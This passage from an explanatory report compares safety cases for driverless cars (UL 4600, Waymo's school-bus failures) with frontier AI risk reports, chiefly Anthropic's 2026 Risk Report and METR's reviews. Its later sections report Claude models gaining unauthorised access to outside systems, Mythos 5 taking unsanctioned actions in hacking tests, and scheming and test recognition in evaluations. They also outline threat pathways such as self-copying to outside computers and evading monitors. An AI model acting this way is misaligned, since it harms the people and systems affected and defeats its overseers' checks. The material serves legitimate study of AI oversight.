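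A domain can also leave out an important condition. Hawkins warns that engineers may then never consider it, and that no published list is guaranteed to be complete. One such list includes traffic laws, social norms and rare events such as police stops. A very detailed description becomes unmanageable, so Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse one and adding detail where it turns out to affect the car.

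### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and wait until the lights go off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the error to a software release that reached most of the fleet that month and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off.

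Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The Austin school district had counted 23 by late January, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

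One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

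The car broke the law in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. By any ordinary description, it was inside its domain. Engineers use the domain to determine what they have to test, and for any car that drives on city streets on a weekday morning, that includes school buses. The September fault also shows that an update can change how a car behaves within an unchanged domain. In January, the car did ask for help but received incorrect help.

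Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 cars, after finding that most of the incidents had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

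Waymo has responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools close in summer, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

A narrower domain would have been a quick remedy. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even a citywide pause of four hours on each of 180 school days would have covered only about 8% of the hours in a year, though these are busy hours. The pause would also have protected children from faults that Waymo had not yet found, such as a remote worker's mistake.

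### Four limits for a financial agent

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, adapt the idea to banks. Hsu used to head the US regulator of national banks, and the project belongs to MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. They argue that one kind of limit is not enough for an agent, which can do many more things than a vehicle that carries passengers between two points, so their profile states four kinds.

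| Limit | What the bank states | Example: an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the agent does by itself, and who takes over if it cannot continue | It recommends a decision, which an analyst must approve |
| Operational design domain | The use, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Alerts about retail customers who split up large sums or move money unusually fast |
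| Actions | Which of 12 classes of action it may and may not take | It may read records and draft a report, but not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer |
| Controls | The safeguards around the agent | Read-only access to customer data and a full record of its work |

A bank can't claim human approval just because its software prompts analysts for it. If the logs show that analysts approve almost everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than the bank says. They suggest planting wrong proposals to see whether analysts catch them, and having the software block any that are approved. Waymo could test its remote workers the same way. But a small test would prove little, because an analyst who catches 45 of 50 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 78% to 97%.

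The paper lists 52 candidate use cases, from complaint handling to tax-loss harvesting, and describes the list as likely to grow. Each use case varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. With only three options for each of the first three factors, and ten jurisdictions, the 52 use cases would produce 14,040 domains. Banks will therefore have to write the domains they need one at a time, and a shared list can give them only a common format.

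An agent should also recognise when a request, document or situation is outside its assessed domain, and stop, refuse or pass it to a person. For example, an agent that writes market research should refuse to handle a margin call, a demand that an investor put up more money to cover possible losses. Hsu and colleagues want banks to test this with cases near the boundary as well as obvious ones. They require a minimum score but don't specify it.

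The profile has three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, the bank describes the agent from its own documents and settings. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest level reached by any of the four limits, so thorough tests of the controls can't make up for a domain that the bank has described but not tested. Some conditions are pass or fail. For example, the alert-sorting agent must never invent a fact in a report, however good its average work is.

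In the paper's examples, a profile lasts one month or until the model, tools or controls change significantly. That leaves little time to build up a failure-free record, so a strict claim would need additional tests or a reason to carry over evidence from the previous month.

Nobody has yet shown that any of this makes agents safer. Hsu and colleagues report no tests, and they plan first to check whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They also say it is not yet known which measurements predict real incidents. In April 2026 US bank regulators left generative AI and agents out of their guidance on model risk, so that guidance gives banks no incentive to find out.

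### One agent's domain, written out

Suppose a Belgian bank wants an agent to deal with customers who dispute a card payment. Its domain might look like this:

| Part of the domain | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults with a personal account, logged in to the bank's app | Login system |
| Subject | Card payments that the customer disputes | The model's reading of each message |
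| Data | That customer's card payments from the past 13 months | Database permissions |
| Tools | Look up payments, open a case, give a temporary credit, reply in the app | The list of tools the bank has connected |
| Spending | €100 per dispute and €20,000 a day across all customers | Payment software |
| Languages | Dutch and French | A language detector |
| Escalation | A person takes over for suspected fraud, legal threats, signs of distress or any other subject | Mostly the model's reading |
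| Safe state | Give no more credits, save the case, and say that a person will reply | Software around the model |
| Expiry | One month, or any change of model, tools or limits | The bank's change records |

Ordinary software can enforce the limits on data, tools and spending regardless of what a customer writes. Even if every customer in a single day deceived the agent, the bank would lose at most €20,000 in credits. The limits on which subjects the agent handles and when it escalates are weaker, because they depend on the model interpreting people's messages correctly.

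Suppose 200 of every 10,000 messages fall outside the agent's domain. If the agent recognises 95% of these, it misses 10, and if it handles half of those badly, there are five failures. On the other 9,800 messages, which are proper disputes, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail about once. Five of the six failures would come from outside the domain, so a bank that tested only proper disputes would underestimate the total by a factor of about six. A more cautious detector would reject more proper disputes. If it wrongly rejects 1% of them, staff will receive 98 proper disputes along with the 190 messages that belong elsewhere.

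The agent can also fail inside its domain, as Waymo's cars did. It might tell a customer with a valid claim for €3,000 that the deadline has passed. It would have used no forbidden tool and spent nothing, but the customer could lose the money by believing it. The bank needs to test separately whether the agent gets the rules right.

### Other ways to draw the boundary

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's precautions after the Hugging Face incident, proposed domains for AI before agents were common. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that assessing a general model without a defined domain is "intractable" because it has too many uses. Aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, and no regulator certifies a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf would similarly require a separate risk assessment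 for each intended use of an AI model.

Khlaaf's domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data or money. Assessors work through combinations of these to find hazards. This could reveal that the bank's agent serves older customers badly, a kind of problem the finance profile leaves to other frameworks. But Khlaaf's list of 17 application areas has a single entry for finance, which is much too coarse to set the limits of one agent's work. Khlaaf also doesn't specify how to estimate the probability of each hazard.

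*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes dividing a car's domain into much smaller "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple backup that can override the AI. In dense traffic, the backup might be radar with emergency braking, while on a highway it might be a camera system that looks further ahead and slows the car. A detector recognises the current situation and selects the backup. The detector must be highly reliable, but its job is simple enough that it may not need AI.

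Software can always detect that an agent is about to use the payment tool, so conditions on tool use could be easier to enforce than conditions on topics such as tax, which are hard to detect in conversation. The bank could put a separate check on each tool, such as a spending limit on credits and a confirmation code for a change of address. These checks would not need to interpret the conversation, but they would not prevent bad advice.

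*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts a domain check between an agent's plan and its actions. An operational layer checks the physical surroundings, the sensors, the time and place, the permissions, and social rules such as privacy. It then sets how much freedom the agent has, which tools it may use, and how long it may work before the next check. In the paper's example, a robot in a care home has to visit three rooms. The layer blocks one room where a medical procedure is under way and lets the robot use a dim corridor at a reduced speed.

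The bank can narrow such a domain gradually instead of switching the agent off. During a wave of card fraud, for example, it could cut the agent's credit limit to zero but let the agent keep opening cases. The paper is a position paper with illustrative estimates, so it doesn't show how well such a layer works in practice.

### Requests with no clear edge

A car can measure how close the rain is to its limit, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an adequate measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle. Changing one word in a message can change the request, and two messages with no words in common can mean the same thing. The bank therefore can't tell its agent to start handing over when a conversation is 80% of the way to the boundary.

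A request that seems innocent can also contain a different task. A customer who doesn't recognise a payment may ask which shop took it and where the shop is, as is normal in a dispute. But if a former partner has the second card on the account, the answer reveals where that person was. A check on the request's subject would let it through, because it is about a disputed payment. The customer may be doing this on purpose or may mean no harm.

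People also find new uses for a tool that works. The bank's staff might notice that the agent writes good letters and start using it for mortgage complaints. A second model could monitor for such drift, but Bensalem and colleagues note that layers built on the same model can fail together.

The problem is greatest for developers of general-purpose models, because Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per use would require them to carry out endless assessments. Banks already face a smaller version of it. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at BNY are building agents on the bank's shared platform, and that a platform at the payments company Stripe gives agents more than a thousand skills and tools. They concede that a single profile for such a platform would be too broad to be meaningful.

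### Permissions, contracts and responsibility

The proposal is to make a narrower claim for the platform, stating the limits on what any agent can do there, such as which data it can reach and which actions it cannot take without approval. The software has to make forbidden actions impossible, because a written policy against them would not be enough. A single counterexample disproves the claim, and the claim does not cover whether an agent does good work. Every agent on the platform also depends on the claim, so one flaw could expose them all.

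Limiting an agent's tools is a good reply to the objection that language has no boundary. An agent without a payment tool can't make a payment, however someone words the request. But permissions have to cover combinations of actions as well as single ones. If one agent may read customer data and another may send email, the two together can leak the data, though neither could alone.

A contract can also limit how a model is used. The developer might sell access only for card disputes and require the bank to report serious failures. The contract settles who has to pay if the bank uses the model for mortgages, but it doesn't help the agent detect a question about mortgages.

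Under this arrangement, the organisation that deploys the agent bears most of the responsibility. It chooses the tools and limits, and Hsu and colleagues require a named owner to sign the profile. This is reasonable for a large bank, which knows its own systems and can afford to test them. A small shop that buys the same agent has neither advantage, so whoever sells it a finished product should set and test the limits.

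A model's developer can't leave all responsibility for validation to its customers, because the developer controls changes to the model. Waymo makes the software and owns every recalled car, so it could update them all in under two weeks. A bank that rents a model may not know how a new version differs from the old one. The developer needs to announce each change, keep the old version available while customers retest, and tell them which uses it has tested.

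A developer that offers a chatbot directly to the public also deploys it. The developer can limit what the chatbot buys or deletes by restricting its tools, but this doesn't limit advice about medicines or debts, which is only text. The developer can't list every use in advance, but it can see from its traffic which uses are common, and it is responsible for testing them because there is no bank or hospital to do so.

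## UL 4600 and Anthropic's risk report: safety cases for cars and frontier AI

A bank that limits its AI agent to card disputes still has to show that the agent is safe within those limits, and no single test will do that. The developer of a driverless car has the same problem, because crash counts, simulations and track tests each cover only part of the risk. A safety case combines this evidence by stating what the developer claims and why the evidence supports it. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American standards organisation UL published in 2020. It is the best-known guide to writing a safety case for a driverless car.

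### What the standard asks for

Under UL 4600, the developer decides how to show that the vehicle is safe, then writes down the claims, arguments and evidence so that someone else can look for flaws. Many other product standards describe a test and a pass mark. A bicycle helmet, for example, passes if it keeps the force on a dummy head below a limit when a machine drops it onto an anvil. UL 4600 sets no such test, minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

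A developer with that much freedom could easily overlook a hazard, as happened with Koopman's scooter that braked hard at speed. The standard therefore contains long lists of prompts about things a safety case might leave out. They cover sensors, software, maintenance, data, testing tools, and people who deal with the car without driving it, such as passengers, pedestrians and mechanics. The prompts come in four grades. A developer must always address the mandatory ones and may skip a required one only if it doesn't apply to the vehicle. It must give a written reason for leaving out a highly recommended one, and recommended ones are optional.

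An assessor independent of the project must then check whether the case meets the standard, for instance whether it answers every relevant prompt. The assessor does not certify that the car is safe, and a car that conforms to UL 4600 can still be dangerous. The standard also lets the developer decide how safe the car must be.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. These are measurements taken while the vehicle is in use, each with a threshold, that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

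### From a claim to an indicator

Suppose a robotaxi company worries that passengers will open a door in front of a passing cyclist. One small branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Passengers open a door into a cyclist's path at most twice in 100,000 drop-offs |
| Argument | Without a warning, this would happen about ten times in 100,000. The car warns passengers when it detects a cyclist, and the warning prevents at least 80% of cases |
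| Evidence | Recordings of earlier drop-offs without a warning, 600 track tests in which the car detected every cyclist, and a trial in which 90 of 100 volunteers waited after the warning |
| Indicator | The number of such door openings each month, counted from the cars' cameras |

The evidence narrowly supports the claim. By the rule of three, the detector misses at most 0.5% of cyclists, and the 95% interval for the share of passengers who wait is about 82% to 95%. But the volunteers knew they were in a trial, and real passengers may be tired or in a hurry.

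If the fleet makes 500,000 drop-offs a month, the claim allows an average of ten of these door openings a month. Suppose the cameras record 20 in the first month. If the true rate were at the limit, 20 or more would occur in only about one month in 290, so the company should conclude that the claim is false. It might then find that the warnings sounded every time but passengers wearing headphones didn't hear them, which would mean the flaw was in the volunteer trial rather than the detector.

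These openings may not have hurt anyone. If one in 50 injures a cyclist, 20 openings cause 0.4 injuries on average, so a company that counted only injuries might not have noticed the problem for months. Similarly, an indicator that tracked the waiting time for remote help could have warned Waymo earlier during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, which serves roughly the same purpose.

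### Waymo's version

Waymo's paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's approach. The top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the car industry's older safety standards. Below it, Waymo sorts hazards into three layers: architectural (the car's hardware and software), behavioural (how the car drives) and operational (running the service). The September 2025 software fault that led cars to pass stopped school buses was behavioural. The remote worker's wrong answer in January about a school bus was operational, so better driving software alone would not have removed that hazard.

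*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 Waymo paper by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, lists twelve criteria for deciding whether a new software version is ready for release. They include predicted crash risk, performance in staged conflicts, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and cybersecurity. Using separate criteria makes it harder for a good crash rate to hide a weakness elsewhere. However, they didn't prevent the school-bus fault from reaching most of the fleet about four months after the paper appeared.

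The papers describe how Waymo builds its safety case, but Waymo has published neither the complete case nor the pass marks behind its decisions. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has audited Waymo's remote assistance programme. Such an audit can check training and procedures, but it can't show the public whether the safety argument for the whole service is sound.

Once they take effect, the UN rules of June 2026 will require a safety case in countries that apply them. The United States does not belong to the treaty behind UN Regulation No. 185. It takes part in a parallel agreement on global technical regulations, but those bind manufacturers only after a country writes them into its own law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and UL 4600 remains voluntary for them at the federal level.

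### Arguments for a frontier model

Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they later spread to other fields, including healthcare and high-rise buildings. Two papers brought them to frontier AI in 2024, both citing this record as a reason to try them.

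*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments by what is supposed to prevent a catastrophe:

| Argument | The developer's claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even if it tried | Testers underestimate the model, or the next version is more capable |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model or its users from causing the harm | Someone finds a way round the safeguards |
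| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but will not | The model behaves well in tests and differently in use |

A fourth argument, deference, relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have already earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mainly on inability arguments at first and to need the others as models improved.

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what a safety case document needs to contain: an objective, such as keeping a certain risk below a certain level, along with arguments, evidence and a scope that says which model and which uses it covers. Buhl and colleagues admitted that it was still largely unclear what a safety case would look like in practice. The idea spread quickly anyway. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and that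 Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, and colleagues proposed a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG means that a safety case should be balanced (weighing safety together with matters such as privacy and fairness), integrated (connecting the technical argument with the social one) and grounded (keeping to established safety practice). The case covers the whole system in its setting, so a hospital using a language model would have to include its staff and procedures as well as the model. This approach suits a hospital better than the model's developer, who doesn't know all the settings where the model will be used.

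### Arguing from tests or from design

Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins et al.), which argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases but left out much of the method. Its main complaint is that a frontier developer trains a model, tests it, and only then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad enough. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the danger, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step in the argument.

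A fair reply is that AI developers have to rely more on tests, because nobody can point to the part of a language model that stops it from lying, as an engine designer can point to the casing that contains a broken blade. But developers still make many decisions during training that affect safety, such as which dangerous material to filter out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Knowing about these decisions also helps an assessor judge the tests. Anthropic's experiments with mock workplaces showed that a low rate of misbehaviour means much less if the developer has trained the model on scenarios resembling the test, and an assessor cannot tell from the final scores alone whether that happened.

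Feakins and colleagues also found gaps between evidence and claims. One published template places evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to connect them. Suppose the model failed all 40 hacking tasks in a test. Even if the tasks were a fair sample, the model might succeed at up to about 7% of similar ones. The developer would also need to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

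Their worked example begins with the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then covers two of the many events that could make this claim false. The first is the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model with different goals behaves well because it is in training. For each event, the case has separate arguments, each supported by evidence, that the developer controls the danger during development, at release and afterwards.

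They also sketch the risk analysis that would come before the argument about weapons. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all the dangerous knowledge in it. Training with human feedback teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but not reliably. The developer therefore adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and training with human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users. A "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept these risks, and the developer records the decision.

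The example shows where each piece of evidence belongs, but not how much evidence would be enough. Feakins and colleagues drew on published research on various models, so the example isn't a safety case for any actual system. In one result they cite, deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Even the lower rate would be alarming in real use, and the researchers who measured it warned that part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

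Deciding what risk to accept is harder. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, Feakins and colleagues note, the severity seems infinite and even a negligible probability looks unacceptable. They turn to the British principle of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner stop when further reductions would require a sacrifice grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This doesn't quite solve the problem, because avoiding an infinite harm would justify any sacrifice, including never releasing the model. British safety regulators also set a ceiling above which they consider a risk intolerable in nearly all circumstances. For a member of the public living with an industrial hazard, the ceiling is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, but there is no agreed ceiling for frontier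 AI.

### Whether a safety case invites wishful thinking

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who examined the records of the Hugging Face attack, objects to the safety case format itself. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt argues that a company trying to make a case for safety will tend to look for reasons to believe it. Greenblatt would rather companies collect the evidence and report how large they think the risk is.

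Safety engineers have seen this danger before. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

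Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has described a badly done safety case, which the profession calls "paper safety". In a proper one, engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development. This only partly answers Greenblatt, because it concerns how engineers should write safety cases, while Greenblatt is worried about what companies under commercial pressure will write. The Nimrod's safety case was badly done even though experienced contractors and an independent adviser worked on it. Changing the title to "risk report" doesn't remove the pressure either. It would probably help more if a company wrote down, before testing, which results would make it give up each claim.

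### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the name Greenblatt prefers and much of the structure of a safety case. One part covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low as of 15 July 2026. The assessment focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2.

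A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from the company's models at the time "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Senior staff disagreed about the increase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The increase is some evidence that a company can reach a less flattering conclusion when it argues its own safety case.

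The argument consists of eight claims. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It treats unknown misalignment as either pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour widely, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and expects little harm from the context-dependent kind. It thinks safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but is less confident that they would contain a pervasively misaligned model. It also claims that its list of threats is sufficient and that nobody is likely to have caused misalignment on purpose.

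Much of this depends on the remaining claim, which comes first in the report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the checks on their behaviour. Finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if this claim is true, but very little evidence otherwise.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that tests would expose such a model 95% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment is

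(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%

If a misaligned model could hide so well that the tests would expose it only 10% of the time, the chance that the model is misaligned would be about 4.5% after a clean result, hardly lower than before. If only one in ten misaligned models could hide this well, the chance would be about 0.7%, and two-thirds of it would come from the models that can hide. More tests of the same kind would mainly reduce the other third.

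### What METR concluded

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

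In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an inability argument and had much less confidence in arguments from control and trustworthiness. Inability arguments stop holding soonest, because each new model is usually more capable than the last. Model 2 was already slightly more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. METR's agreement about July therefore gives little support to the same claim about a much stronger model.

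Agreeing with a conclusion is also different from accepting the case for it. A UL 4600 assessor who believed a car was safe but found a gap in the argument would have to send the case back. METR has drawn this distinction with Anthropic before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

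The public saw less of the evidence on misalignment than METR did. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outsider with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. The review criticised the company for redacting in full an incident that it ranked among the most informative about alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, according to The Next Web.

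Companies have reasons to withhold evidence, since details of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Waymo keeps its safety case private, while Anthropic has published far more of its argument. But a redacted safety case can't fully serve its purpose, because outsiders can't look for flaws in evidence they can't see.

### Anthropic's report beside UL 4600

Anthropic's list of hazards has eight pathways to catastrophe, including weakening safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. This is more specific than many discussions of AI risk. Under UL 4600, a car developer has to respond to prompts that other people wrote, partly from experience with earlier failures, whereas Anthropic drew up its own pathways and then argued that they were sufficient. Models have several times broken into a stranger's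 computer to complete a test, which doesn't clearly fit any of the eight. Anthropic could reply that none of those cases was catastrophic, but that would leave open whether misaligned goals in general become a hazard only once they could cause billions of dollars in damage, a question Feakins and colleagues raise. Engineers in UL 4600's field study near misses because similar events could later cause harm.

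Indicators are harder to compare, because the main claims in the report use words such as "unlikely" and "low". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies' safety claims are generally too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks companies should first publish much more evidence and outside researchers should investigate open questions instead of checking a finished case. That seems right for claims about whether a model has hidden goals, because nobody yet knows what to measure, but other claims could have indicators now.

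One candidate is how long Anthropic takes to discover a serious incident. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 test records and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found a fourth in August, while collecting records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that incident to January, about seven months before it was found. A claim that staff would find such incidents within, say, a week would have failed in a way everyone could see.

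Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and it could have missed four or five more. The uncertainty is larger still because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like. Anthropic could better measure how many incidents the search catches by hiding a few hundred varied, artificial ones among the records and counting how many it finds.

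METR is a separate organisation, so its review was more independent than one by Anthropic's own staff, but the terms of the review were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For the 2025 pilot, METR had received redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

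An evaluator can get more access without the public learning more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was at least free to say that evidence had been redacted. Cotra points out that publishing the evidence also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which matters when a company chooses who reviews it. Unlike a UL 4600 assessor, METR has no agreed standard to check Anthropic's report against, so it has to decide what a good argument would need to contain as well as judge Anthropic's.

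Under UL 4600, a safety case should change when an indicator shows that a claim no longer holds. Anthropic's report describes the situation on one date, and new evidence arrived almost immediately. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of those runs when it published its conclusion later that month. It published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, three days after METR's review of the August report.

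Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access. But the runs are directly relevant to how much harm to expect from known misalignment, which is one of the eight claims. A car company that learned of a similar result would have to check whether its claim still held before relying on it again. Anthropic could have postponed its conclusion about Mythos 5, or published it with a date by which it would reconsider.

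Fixed thresholds would help only if the developer can't move them too easily. The August report also revised Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as discovering that a measurement misses what matters. An independent assessor could require the developer to report results against both the old and new thresholds for a while, so that readers can see whether the model or the threshold has changed.

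## Germany's 2017 ethics rule: deploying an imperfect system that reduces harm

A safety case can show how much risk remains, but somebody has to decide whether to accept it. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people, including lawyers, engineers, car company executives and an auxiliary bishop, to draw up ethical rules for driverless cars. The group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules the following June.

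Under the second rule, the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". A company therefore may not launch a car that is worse than human drivers in the hope that it will improve. Under the third rule, once this condition is met, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

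### The rule as an inequality

Let H be the harm to expect in a year if people go on driving, and A the harm to expect if automated cars take over some of the trips. The rule is

H − A > 0

Adding up deaths, injuries and damage requires deciding how much each counts. Suppose a car prevents ten deaths but causes 300 more broken bones. The car reduces total harm if one death counts as much as 50 broken bones, but increases it if one death counts as much as 20. The commission ranked people above animals and property but didn't say how to weigh different injuries against each other. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, a 2020 paper on when to launch self-driving cars, notes that people usually state the balance in deaths alone and recommends including injuries. It also recommends checking whether the risk to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users increases.

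An invented city shows why that check matters:

| Group | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 25 | −35 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | −40 |

The total falls by 40, so the cars satisfy the inequality, but five more cyclists die each year. A stricter rule would require that harm not rise for any group.

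In its licensing rule, the commission mentions only overall harm. When it discusses how to program cars for unavoidable crashes, however, it accepts reducing the number of victims only if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this with vaccination, which is in everyone's interest as long as nobody knows who will suffer the side effects. Many of the city's cyclists could accept that argument, because they also travel by car. If someone's yearly risk of death was six in a million in cars and one in a million on a bicycle, their total risk would fall from seven in a million to four, but someone who only cycles would be worse off.

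The commission also wrote that automated driving functions must be "statistically safer than human drivers", but did not say how much safer or how to establish this. RAND's mileage calculation showed that the proof would be available only after a system was licensed, so in practice a regulator has to apply the rule to a forecast of the system's safety.

### What waiting for better cars would cost

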